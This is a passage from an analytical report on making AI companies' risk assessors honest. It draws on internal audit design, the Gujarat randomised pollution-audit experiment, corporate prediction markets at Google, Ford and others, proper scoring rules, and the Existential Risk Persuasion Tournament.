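Under the proposal, a chief audit executive draws up an annual audit plan for the board to approve. The auditors can examine the model and its tests, surrounding systems such as monitoring and access controls, or how the company makes decisions. Audits of decision-making are the cheapest and stay relevant longest, but they can miss technical failures. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company that had documented risk registers and incident policies but didn't fix a known software flaw, which attackers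 exploited in 2017.

The main objection to independence is that it reduces assessors' access and expertise. The people who best understand a company's models usually work on them, and the company has good security reasons to keep outsiders away from its most sensitive systems. NASA's independent technical authority had a similar problem because it was distant from the engineering. Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff the unit.

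| Who does the audits | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | They know the company and can see sensitive material securely | Outsiders may distrust the results, and auditors hired from safety teams may end up checking their own work |
| Employees with outside specialists | The company can limit what outsiders see while drawing on their skills | Responsibility can become unclear, and sharing information safely takes careful planning |
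| An outside firm | It looks independent and can start quickly | It knows less about the company's systems, must receive sensitive data, and may want to sell the company other services |

Gomez and colleagues favour keeping a chief audit executive on staff who can bring in specialists. This is a sensible compromise, but outsiders who can't see the underlying evidence may have to trust the company's answers. The arrangement can also change. Monzo, a British online bank, used an outside firm for all its internal audits in 2018 but did most of them itself by 2024.

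Keeping audits in step with model releases is harder. Companies normally audit even their high-risk areas only about once a year, but Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major AI model releases at about 110 days, so three models could come out between audits. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks and would fit between releases, but it gives more limited assurance. More frequent full audits would take staff time away from safety work.

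Schuett also doubted how independent an internal audit unit could be in a company its founders still run. A reporting line to the board would not have saved Moore's job if Crosby could still dismiss him. An AI company could let its chief executive propose dismissing the chief audit executive or the head of risk assessment, but require its non-executive directors to approve the dismissal by vote. It could also send the reasons to an external reviewer.

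## The Gujarat audit experiment: changing who chooses and pays the assessor

The most direct test available of whether better incentives make assessors more honest is an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly moved about half of 473 factories to a new kind of audit, in which the factory no longer chose or paid its auditor. Independent engineers then repeated some of the auditors' measurements. The random assignment avoided a problem with the studies of bank risk officers, which could not rule out that cautious banks appoint stronger risk officers.

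### Readings just under the limit

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996. Each year, factories in highly polluting industries had to hire a private audit firm and send its report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The auditors had to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases.

The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, the board recertified audit teams every two years, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose that certificate. But factories could still shop around for a lenient auditor. They paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably didn't take all the samples. The board thought the reports were useless and barely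 reviewed them.

Duflo and colleagues compared auditors' reports with independent measurements at factories that stayed in the old system. The gap between the two was especially clear for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gases.

| Particulate readings under the old system | Auditors' reports | Independent measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit | 93% | 41% |
| Just under it (75–100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |

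Some factories were much cleaner than their auditors reported, probably because writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring. These auditors were mostly giving every factory the same safe answer rather than shading each result. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

### The four changes

For the 2009 and 2010 audits, 233 factories used the new system and 240 kept the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, and a factory could not dismiss its auditor to get a better report. The researchers paid the auditors from a central pool, so the factories no longer paid them. The fee was 45,000 rupees whatever the auditor found, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.

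Engineers from independent colleges also back-checked a random 20% of the readings. They arrived unannounced, typically 10 days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not when one would happen. The colleges audited a different class of factory, so they did not compete with the auditors for clients.

In the second year, the researchers added a bonus for accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The bonus did not raise the average fee, which stayed at 45,000 rupees.

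The accuracy score averaged an auditor's errors across pollutants, so errors in opposite directions could cancel out. Averaging is a reasonable way to detect a general bias towards low readings, but at an AI company it would let an assessor offset an understated danger by exaggerating another.

### More honest reports and less pollution

The share of readings that falsely showed compliance fell from 29% to about 5%. Auditors in the new system probably still understated some pollution, because 39% of the particulate readings they reported were just under the limit, compared with 14% in the independent measurements.

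Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it audited a factory under the new system. More honest firms joining the new system therefore can't explain the improvement. Higher income alone can't explain it either, since a firm had the same money whichever factory it was auditing.

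Roughly three in ten factories in each group submitted no audit in a given year, and the dirtiest factories may have had the most reason not to submit one. Adjusting for differences between the factories that did and didn't submit audits left the fall in false compliance largely unchanged.

Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, according to a survey of both groups about six months after the last audits. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the old system increased the estimated fall, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest readings. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party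 audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research centre to which all four researchers belong, reports a 28% fall for air and water combined, without showing the weak result for air.

The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This matches how the board punished offenders. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times. Factories responded to honest reports where they expected the board to act on them. Similarly, AI companies will probably ignore honest warnings if their leaders face no consequences for doing so.

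### Which change mattered?

The researchers introduced the changes together because they had too few factories to test each one separately. They also thought that some of the changes would do little alone. An auditor could accept a higher fee and still not measure anything, and without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients even if someone checked the readings. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely.

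Changes in reported pollution over time provide some separate evidence on the bonus. During the first year, auditors at new-system factories reported less pollution each season, as they would if the factories were cleaning up. When the bonus began, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old-system factories, then started falling again. The researchers concluded that the bonus made reports more accurate.

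They may be right, but other things changed around the same time. The researchers showed auditors how accurate their first-year readings had been, which might have improved their work without any bonus. They also reassigned auditors at the start of each year. If auditors were strict with an unfamiliar factory and grew more lenient over time, reported pollution would follow much the same pattern. The bonus is promising, but nobody has isolated its effect.

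The evidence on back-checks alone is tentative too. Near the end of the experiment, engineers back-checked some old-system factories, whose auditors had not expected it. Audit firms whose clients had just been checked then reported more accurately at old-system factories, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

### What Gujarat kept

The board extended the reform to the whole state in 2015. 3ie, a non-profit organisation that funded the study, lists random assignment, a preset fee and rechecks by academic auditors as features of the new scheme, but does not list the accuracy bonus. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither officials nor auditors can influence who audits a particular factory.

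Neither J-PAL nor 3ie gives figures for how honest the audits have been since then. This matters because Duflo and colleagues warned that the results could weaken over time, for example if back-checkers began colluding with auditors. A two-year experiment could easily be too short to show that.

National audit rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) now require random assignment across the country but leave the fees to later guidelines. The provisions on assignment, fees and conduct include neither back-checks nor an accuracy bonus. If the researchers are right that the parts of the Gujarat package depend on each other, random assignment alone may achieve much less than the package did. There are no results yet, because in late May 2026 the National Productivity Council, the government body that runs the scheme, had not opened applications for auditors.

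### The same conflict in credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies have the same conflict on a much larger scale, because a company that issues bonds usually pays the agency that rates them. Günter Strobl and Han Xia (2011), whose study Duflo and colleagues summarise, compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was larger where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. A difference in the agencies' methods wouldn't obviously produce that pattern on its own.

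### Choosing and paying assessors at an AI company

Inside an AI company, the team that builds a model corresponds to the factory, and the board corresponds to the regulator. The board could stop that team from choosing its assessor or influencing the assessor's pay. But the assessors would still work for the same company as the builders, whereas Gujarat's auditors were separate firms. Outside assessors are a closer match. AI companies could pay into a common fund that an independent body would use to hire assessors and assign them to companies. At present the companies choose their own outside assessors, as OpenAI did with its four embedded organisations and Anthropic does with the external reviewers of its Risk Reports.

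Random assignment needs a reasonably large pool of assessors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while an AI company may employ only two or three people who can judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business. A company could also keep its usual expert as lead assessor and randomly select the person who checks the work.

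An AI company could more easily copy a check on the fee. In Gujarat, an audit priced below the cost of taking the measurements was a warning sign that the readings might be false, even before anyone repeated them. An AI company's board could similarly check whether assessors received the staff time and computing power their test plan required.

### What a back-check can and can't verify

An AI model is in one way easier to back-check than a factory, because a company can save the exact model its assessors tested, while a factory's pollution changes from day to day. Other parts of an assessment are much harder to check.

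| Part of the assessment | How someone else could check it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Rerun the test on the saved model with the same settings | Whether the test measures the real danger |
| Transcript reviews | Reread a random sample without seeing the first reader's labels | Rare problems outside the sample |
| Survey counts, such as how many staff think the model could do their job | Recount the original answers and contact some respondents again | Whether respondents were candid or correct |
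| Incident logs | Start from the raw monitoring records and see which incidents reached the log | Incidents that monitoring missed |
| Probability of a catastrophe | Ask another assessor for a separate estimate | Which estimate is closer to the truth |

Gujarat's 20% sample might be too small for an AI company. In the earlier payoff example, a back-check needed a 14% chance of catching shading to deter an assessor who put the danger at 10%. If the company repeats a fifth of the work, each repeat must expose shading at least 70% of the time. For an assessor who put the danger at 1%, the required chance was 19.4%, so each repeat would have to expose shading at least 97% of the time.

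Random samples can also miss the few results that matter most. Suppose an assessor reads 2,000 transcripts of a model's behaviour and wrongly labels ten alarming ones as harmless. A second reader who checks 200 at random has about a 35% chance of seeing none of the ten. In Gujarat, one missed reading made little difference to the overall results, but those ten transcripts could be all the evidence against a launch. The company should therefore check more of the evidence behind the main conclusion, and it could plant a few known problems to see whether the assessor reports them.

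It should also choose what to check from the original test plan, not the finished report. Otherwise an assessor can avoid a back-check by leaving a test out of the report, much as a factory could avoid an unfavourable audit by not submitting one.

An estimate of the probability of a catastrophe can't be checked by taking a second reading, as a pollution measurement can. Suppose one assessor puts the risk at 2% a year and another at 10%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 82% if the first were right and 35% if the second were, so even a catastrophe-free decade would not settle which estimate was correct. A second opinion can reveal disagreement, but paying assessors to agree would encourage both to give whatever answer they thought was conventional.

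If reviewers check only the measurable parts of an assessment, an assessor who knows that they will rerun every test may report the scores accurately and understate the risk in the conclusion instead. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that strong rewards for the measurable parts of a job can draw effort away from the rest.

A company can make this harder by asking for the probability in steps. Suppose an assessor estimates a 50% chance that a capable group seeks the model's help with a weapon, a 20% chance that the model can provide help that works, and a 10% chance that the safeguards fail to stop it. Multiplied together, these give a 1% risk. If a back-check finds that the safeguards fail 40% of the time, the estimate rises to 4%. The assessor could still cancel the increase by lowering the first figure, which nobody can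 measure, so the company should record all three figures before the back-check begins.

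## Forecasting markets at Google, Ford and other companies: keeping score

If an assessor makes many forecasts, a company can compare them with the outcomes and reward the assessor for accuracy. This lets the company evaluate probabilities, which a back-check can't verify. Several large companies have tried this approach with internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions that matter to the business.

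### How an internal market works

Suppose employees can trade a contract that pays $1 if a new product ships by 30 September and nothing if it doesn't. The contract costs 70 cents. An employee who puts the chance at 50% expects it to be worth 50 cents, so it makes sense to sell, which pushes the price down. A colleague who puts the chance at 80% should buy. The price at which trading settles serves as the group's estimate of the probability. Employees can express doubt by selling, without having to tell a manager that the product will be late.

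In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied three of the largest corporate forecasting markets, at Google, Ford and a basic-materials conglomerate they call Firm X. Their 2013 working paper of the same title describes how the markets worked.

| | Google, 2005–2007 | Ford, 2010 | Firm X, 2008–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traders | 1,465, from a market open to all staff | 902, from departments with relevant expertise | 57, chosen by hand |
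| Main questions | Whether the company would meet its quarterly goals | Weekly sales of six models, and whether focus groups would like new features | Economic figures, commodity prices and politics |
| Reward | A raffle with $10,000 in prizes each quarter | A lottery for $100 gift certificates | Publicity for the best traders |

Google's staff traded in play money, so they could win a prize but not lose their own money. The company had missed its goal of hiring a senior executive for a new project for six quarters in a row, and traders gave it very little chance of succeeding in the next one. "I am shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company," a senior executive joked at a staff meeting, before explaining that management had changed its plans for the post. Google filled the post that quarter. A single anecdote can't establish that the market caused this, but managers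 did learn something from the price that few employees would have volunteered.

### Were the markets accurate?

Ford's forecasting market predicted weekly sales with an average squared error about a quarter lower than that of the company's expert forecasters. The comparison covers only 78 forecasts, and if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Google's market beat its benchmark by a similar margin, and chance is a much less plausible explanation there, but the benchmark was weaker. The organisers got it by asking product managers to divide the possible results into equally likely ranges, and the managers may not have worked very hard at it. At Firm X, the market improved on similar benchmarks by 8% to 9%.

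Ford's other market did badly. Employees predicted whether focus groups would show enough interest in possible car features, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner. They greatly overestimated the appeal of features they disagreed about among themselves. The market ran in its original form for only about two weeks, so traders had little time to learn.

Hewlett-Packard had tried the idea earlier. Chen and Plott ran 12 small markets there between 1996 and 1999, most of them on the sales of particular products (*Information Aggregation Mechanisms*, 2002). The company had official forecasts for eight of the 12, and the market was closer in six of those. The improvement was modest, with an average error of 20% for the market and 22% for the official forecast. If anything, this understates the market's value, because the people who wrote the official forecasts sometimes seem to have looked at the market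 first.

Hewlett-Packard also used its official forecasts to set pay and sales quotas. A salesperson who expects a good quarter has a reason to hide it, because a higher forecast means a higher quota. The market rewarded accuracy separately, which weakened that incentive. AI companies create a similar conflict when they use one risk estimate both to inform leaders and to decide whether a team may launch.

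### Who was too optimistic at Google

Prices in Google's prediction markets were too high for outcomes that were good for Google. Nearly all of this optimism came from questions about whether a team would finish a project on time. Other things being equal, a contract that paid $1 if the team met its deadline sold for about 24 cents too much. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found no clear optimism about product quality or demand, and traders were slightly too pessimistic about outside news. Firm X's markets, which covered only events outside the company, showed almost no bias of any kind.

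The people working on a project, and their friends, were more likely than others to bet on its success. They may have been shading their bets to impress management, or they may have believed in their own work. The evidence points to some of each. Trying to impress management would explain why the optimism was greatest where employees controlled the result, but not why new hires were especially optimistic, which looks more like inexperience, or why prices for good outcomes rose by three or four percentage points just after a 2% rise in Google's share price, which looks more like mood.

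The optimistic bias had essentially disappeared by the end of the period. Traders with good records bet against the optimists and made money, while those with poor records tended to drop out. Programmers and staff at the two main offices, who knew enough to judge a project but had little at stake in it, also traded against the bias. But Google's second market, which opened in 2020, showed an optimistic bias again, so a company can't assume that the bias won't return when new people join.

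An AI company that let only the builders of a model bet on its safety tests would probably get prices that understated the risk. It would also need traders who understood the model but had no stake in its success, and whose views were reasonably independent of each other. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that Google employees who sat within a few feet of each other traded alike, so ten traders in one room may contribute far fewer than ten independent opinions.

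### Why a proper scoring rule rewards honesty

A company can also score each assessor's probability estimates directly, without a market. The most obvious scoring method encourages false reports. Suppose the company penalises assessors by the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An assessor who believes the chance is 10% expects a penalty of 0.18 for reporting 10%, but only 0.10 for reporting 0%. This rule therefore rewards assessors for reporting a 0% chance of any danger they think less likely than not.

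The Brier score solves this by squaring the gap. If the assessor believes the probability is *p* and reports *r*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*².

Multiplying this out and rearranging gives

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *r*)².

The first part depends only on what the assessor believes, so the report cannot change it. The second part is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero when *r* equals *p* and positive otherwise. Since a lower score is better, the assessor does best by reporting their true belief. For a belief of 10%, the figures are as follows.

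| Reported probability | Expected Brier score | Cost of misreporting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0981 | 0.0081 |
| 10% | 0.0900 | 0 |
| 19% | 0.0981 | 0.0081 |
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.1600 |

Unlike heavy penalties for missed dangers, the rule penalises overstating a risk as well as understating it, but the cost of understating it is small. Suppose a company pays $10,000 for a perfect forecast and deducts $10,000 times the Brier score. An assessor who believes the risk is 10% but reports 1% loses $81 on average. If the same assessor has a $20,000 launch bonus, and an honest report would make the launch 10 percentage points less likely, honesty costs them $2,000 on average. To outweigh that, the company would have to raise the $10,000 to about $247,000 for every forecast, so abolishing the launch bonus would be far cheaper.

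Google's prizes were only about $25 to $100 per active trader each quarter, yet its forecasts were fairly good. Small rewards seem to be enough when people have little reason to misstate their views. Small rewards worked less well for forecasts of project deadlines, where some traders did have a reason to misstate theirs.

Other proper scoring rules distribute the penalties differently. The logarithmic rule scores assessors by the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened. For an assessor who believes 10%, reporting 1% lowers the expected score nearly five times as much as reporting 19%, so the rule suits a company that worries more about understated risks than exaggerated ones. But an assessor who reports 0% gets an infinitely bad score if the event happens, so the company has to set a minimum reportable probability, such as 0.1%.

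Ford and Firm X built this rule into their markets. Their software always offered to trade, at a price that rose when people bought and fell when they sold. Under its formula, a trader who moves the price from 10% to 30% gains 1.10 units if the event happens and loses 0.25 units if it doesn't. Traders expect to gain most by moving the price to the probability they believe is right. This incentive holds even with a single trader, which could be useful for a question that only two or three people at an AI company are qualified to answer.

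Scores also build up a record, which may matter more to an assessor than the payments. Suppose an assessor regularly says 1% when the true chance is 10%. In 100 separate forecasts, about ten of the events will happen instead of one. The chance that at least five happen is 98%, compared with 0.3% if the 1% forecasts were right. The company can then see that something is wrong, although it can't tell from the record alone whether the assessor deliberately understated the risk or made a mistake. This method needs many forecasts of events that happen fairly often, so it helps little with catastrophes that may never occur or that the company's own precautions prevent.

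### The trouble with a prize for the best forecaster

A company that gives a single prize to whoever has the best Brier score removes the score's incentive to report honestly. Suppose 20 assessors believe that an event has a 10% chance. If they all say so, they tie, and each has a one-in-20 chance of the prize. But an assessor who says 5% instead will beat the other 19 if the event doesn't happen, which they all believe is 90% likely.

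The others can work this out too and will lower their own figures. Once everyone has reached 0%, an assessor who says 1% will win whenever the event happens, which raises their chance of winning from 5% to 10%. Each assessor is now choosing a number to differ from their colleagues' numbers, and what they believe about the danger hardly matters. A longer contest reduces the role of luck, but anyone who has fallen behind still has a reason to gamble on extreme forecasts.

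Google avoided this by turning play money into raffle tickets. A trader with twice as much play money had twice the chance of a prize, so there was no special reward for coming first. An assessor's tickets could likewise increase linearly as their average Brier score fell. But a mediocre forecaster sometimes wins, which may annoy the better ones.

How much a contest distorts forecasts probably depends on what people can win. Firm X publicised its best traders but gave no monetary prizes. In theory, this should have led traders to bet too much on unlikely events, since a successful long shot is the quickest way to the top of a ranking. Cowgill and Zitzewitz looked for this effect and didn't find it. Recognition alone may be too weak an incentive to distort forecasts much, but a promotion or a large bonus for the year's best forecaster would probably distort them more.

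### Six years of intelligence forecasts

Professional analysts are a closer parallel to risk assessors than employees who bet in their spare time. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa from 2005 to 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts attached numerical probabilities to their forecasts, such as a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Experts from outside the division then established what had happened.

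The forecasts were very good. Their average Brier score was 0.074, whereas always forecasting the overall frequency of the events would have scored 0.240. In 94% of cases the analysts were on the right side of 50%. The researchers left out forecasts with vague wording or unclear outcomes, which could have made the analysts look more accurate than they were. But when the researchers put either group back in with cautious assumptions, the average score was still below 0.10.

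The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Their probabilities were too close to 50%, and the best-fitting correction would have changed a 75% forecast to 90% and a 25% forecast to 10%. They were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a larger follow-up, also found good calibration and underconfidence.

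An underconfident assessor overstates unlikely dangers but understates likely ones, so underconfidence differs from over-warning. At an AI company, it would mean too much alarm over a harm with a 10% chance and too little over one with a 90% chance. Telling the assessor to be more cautious, or less, would improve only one of those forecasts. The company would need a record like the Canadian one to discover the pattern, and even then a correction that suits one team may not suit another.

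Mandel and Barnes think the analysts may have been careful because they had to defend their judgements to their managers and other sceptical readers. That is a guess, since there was no comparison group, but it fits with the analysts being most underconfident on important questions. The analysts also had no product to launch, and their job was to inform policy without recommending any. So the study suggests that professionals can give useful probabilities on difficult subjects, but it provides no evidence that they would do so if honesty threatened their bonuses.

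It also shows how much preparation scoring requires. About one forecast in six used words such as "could" or "might", which were too vague to convert into a number. Of the forecasts with numbers, about a fifth described the event too loosely for the experts to decide whether it had happened. Intelligence agencies rarely keep score. They don't usually record outcomes, many analysts dislike giving numbers, and some people may fear what a scorecard would reveal.

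An organisation may not need a market to get good forecasts. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, a commentary on research into an internal market at American intelligence agencies, points out that people who wrote down their own probabilities did as well as the market. For a small group of assessors, individual forecasts are easier to organise, and they also show the board what each assessor believes.

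### Why companies give up

Accuracy hasn't been enough to keep these programmes running. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies whose senior managers shut down or restricted an internal market after it forecast problems with a project. One of the projects later became a well-known failure. The managers may not have wanted a public measure of their project's progress. They may also have already known about the problems and feared that the market price would discourage staff. Companies can have a legal reason as well, because a forecast that an important project will fail may be inside information, which would limit employees' freedom to trade the company's shares. Google excluded goals closely tied to its share price, such as advertising revenue, from its market.

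Google's first market closed in 2011 for a different reason. Its founders had hoped to turn it into a public product, but US gambling law prevented this, and they failed to persuade regulators to allow it. Dan Schwarz, a Google engineer, started a second market, Gleangen, in April 2020. Schwarz (2024) recounts in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* that about 15,000 employees had bet on it by late 2022, yet he struggled for almost three years to get official staff for it.

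Managers in charge of forecasting demand for data centres mostly accepted that Gleangen would make their forecasts more accurate. But hundreds of people used those forecasts, and the managers had incentives to make the process transparent, adjustable and compatible with other systems, and little to gain from better accuracy. Schwarz had met a blunter objection at Waymo, Google's self-driving car affiliate, where he built a prototype that forecast safety measurements. A vice-president told him that it would help spread safety information across the company, which the vice-president's division aimed to restrict.

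Schwarz partly blames himself for not finding out what managers needed. In 2022 Gleangen ran a contest on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, with questions such as whether Google would build such a model into Gmail by the following spring. Six months into the contest, OpenAI released ChatGPT and surprised Google's leaders, who would have had more use for forecasts about Microsoft and OpenAI. Schwarz concludes that forecasts about competitors are easier to introduce because they don't embarrass anyone inside the company. That is good commercial advice, but a risk assessor's forecasts are useful because they concern the company's own product and may be unwelcome.

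Markets also need enough traders. Hewlett-Packard's last market had seven active participants, and its organisers regularly added about five staff who knew little about the subject to keep trading going. Schwarz wrote and settled more than a thousand questions himself and spent a weekend putting up flyers in Google's bathrooms. He cites *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) for the rule that a market must cost less than its information is worth. Even an accurate forecast is worth very little if no manager has agreed to use it. An AI company's board could decide in advance what a given forecast would trigger, such as a second week of testing if the chance of a missed danger exceeds 5%.

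### Scoring forecasts at an AI company

According to Schwarz, an Anthropic engineer announced at a 2024 conference that the company has an internal prediction market with a "focus on decision-makers". Anthropic doesn't appear to have published any results from it. As of early December 2026, no AI company seems to have published scored staff forecasts of test results or safety incidents.

Such forecasts are possible. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared predictions by subject experts and by people with strong forecasting records with the result of a randomised trial, which tested whether AI models helped novices do laboratory work. A company could ask its own assessors similar questions before each round of tests:

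- Will the model score above the warning line on the laboratory test?
- Will the red team get past the safeguards within ten days?
- How many serious incidents will monitoring record in the first 90 days of staff use?
- Will a back-check overturn any of the report's main findings?

All of these questions will have answers within months, and a model's builders could forecast them too. If the builders' forecasts were regularly more optimistic than the results, the board would know roughly how much to discount their next assurance. The board should score forecasts made shortly before a launch separately, as with the banks' risk figures.

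People who can influence an outcome shouldn't earn anything from forecasting it. A tester who predicts that the red team will fail could rig the test, and an engineer who predicts an incident has a small incentive not to prevent it. Betting on public markets would create the same conflict with real money. Employers already worry about staff who bet on inside information, and Parisi (2026), in *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets*, mentions allegations involving employees of Google and KPMG. An AI company should forbid its assessors from betting on its models outside its own scheme.

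The forecasts could also come from AI systems, which have no job at the company to lose. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes that an outside body build forecasting systems from AI models and give them read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. The systems would estimate the chance of specific disasters up to a year ahead, and a high estimate would trigger regulation. The proposal requires companies to open their most sensitive material to an outsider and to trust AI models to judge the dangers of other AI models. Such a system could first be tested on the same four questions as the company's assessors, so that the regulator could compare their scores before anyone relied on it.

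## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: scoring forecasts of rare disasters

Scores work for questions that resolve within months, but a board also wants to know how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe, and that question may never resolve. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated how likely AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers were to kill a large part of humanity by 2100. The organisers had to find ways to reward honest answers that nobody could check for decades.

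### Four months of argument

The participants included 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events up to about two years ahead, and 80 specialists in the dangers being forecast. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists, and revised them. Next, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of specialists for a second discussion. Finally, they showed everyone the other teams' forecasts and arguments. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an economic study that relies on the results, reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process.

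The recruitment notice, *participate in the hybrid forecasting persuasion tournament*, offered participants between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid once the answers were known. For later dates, they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. They also gave prizes for good written arguments.

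The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The AI figures come from a post that Rose Hadshar co-authored with the institute, and the totals come from the institute's 2023 announcement, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI reduces the population below 5,000 | 0.38% | 3% |
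| Any cause kills more than 10% within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Any cause reduces the population below 5,000 | 1% | 6% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI, and four months of paid argument barely changed that. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, thought the debate was spread over too many questions. The specialists may also have been an unusual sample. Readers of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the specialists had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They also noted that 42% of the specialists had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

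### The first answers

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and specialists had both underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to that result and the outcomes of three language model benchmarks, compared with 24.6% for specialists.

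Specialists were less accurate than superforecasters on other questions. For example, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median specialist 0.60 million. Overall, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individuals in neither group beat a simple prediction of no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen.

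The institute also checked whether people with better short-run scores held different views about the long run. The correlations were all close to zero, for AI and the other dangers. So neither the superforecasters' strong records nor their poor forecasts of AI progress show whether fears about AI are justified.

After the tournament, the institute asked some participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 rose only from 0.225% to 1%, while the AI specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. Faster progress should presumably have changed the superforecasters' estimates somewhat, but these results suggest that much of the disagreement is about what such an AI would do, which a mathematics contest can't settle.

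### Telling 5% from 1%

Rarity alone makes an understated forecast hard to detect. Suppose the true chance of a serious incident is 5% on each of many separate occasions. An honest assessor reports 5% every time, and another reports 1%. Under the Brier score, they receive the following penalties.

| Outcome | Says 5% | Says 1% | Extra penalty for saying 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident (5% of the time) | 0.9025 | 0.9801 | 0.0776 |
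| No incident (95% of the time) | 0.0025 | 0.0001 | −0.0024 |

The average extra penalty is

0.05 × 0.0776 − 0.95 × 0.0024 = 0.0016.

It varies a great deal from one forecast to the next. The two possible values are 0.08 apart, so the standard deviation is

0.08 × √(0.05 × 0.95) = 0.0174.

Over *n* independent forecasts, the standard error of the average is 0.0174 divided by √*n*. For the expected gap of 0.0016 to equal two standard errors, a common test of whether a difference is more than luck, the company needs

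*n* = (2 × 0.0174 ÷ 0.0016)², or about 475 forecasts.

Even then, the gap it observes will be smaller than two standard errors about half the time. If major releases come about 110 days apart, collecting enough forecasts at one per release would take 143 years. The logarithmic rule cuts the number of forecasts needed to about 300, which is still far too many. Forecasts about the same model also tend to be right or wrong together, so a company needs more of them than the formula gives.

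A short record can easily mislead. Over 20 forecasts, there is a 36% chance that no incident occurs, in which case the assessor who said 1% scores better.

The tournament's forecasts for 2100 are even harder to score, because there is only one world to observe. Suppose a reader gives equal credence to the superforecasters' 2.13% and the specialists' 12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100. If none occurs, the reader should raise their credence in the superforecasters' figure only to about 53%. Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) makes the same point without the arithmetic.

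Estimates of small probabilities can also depend on the format in which people give them. When the institute surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds gave estimates about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. One of its employees thought the effect was probably weaker among tournament participants, who knew more about the subject or about probability. Still, a company should use one format throughout, because readers could mistake the effect of a new format for a change in risk.

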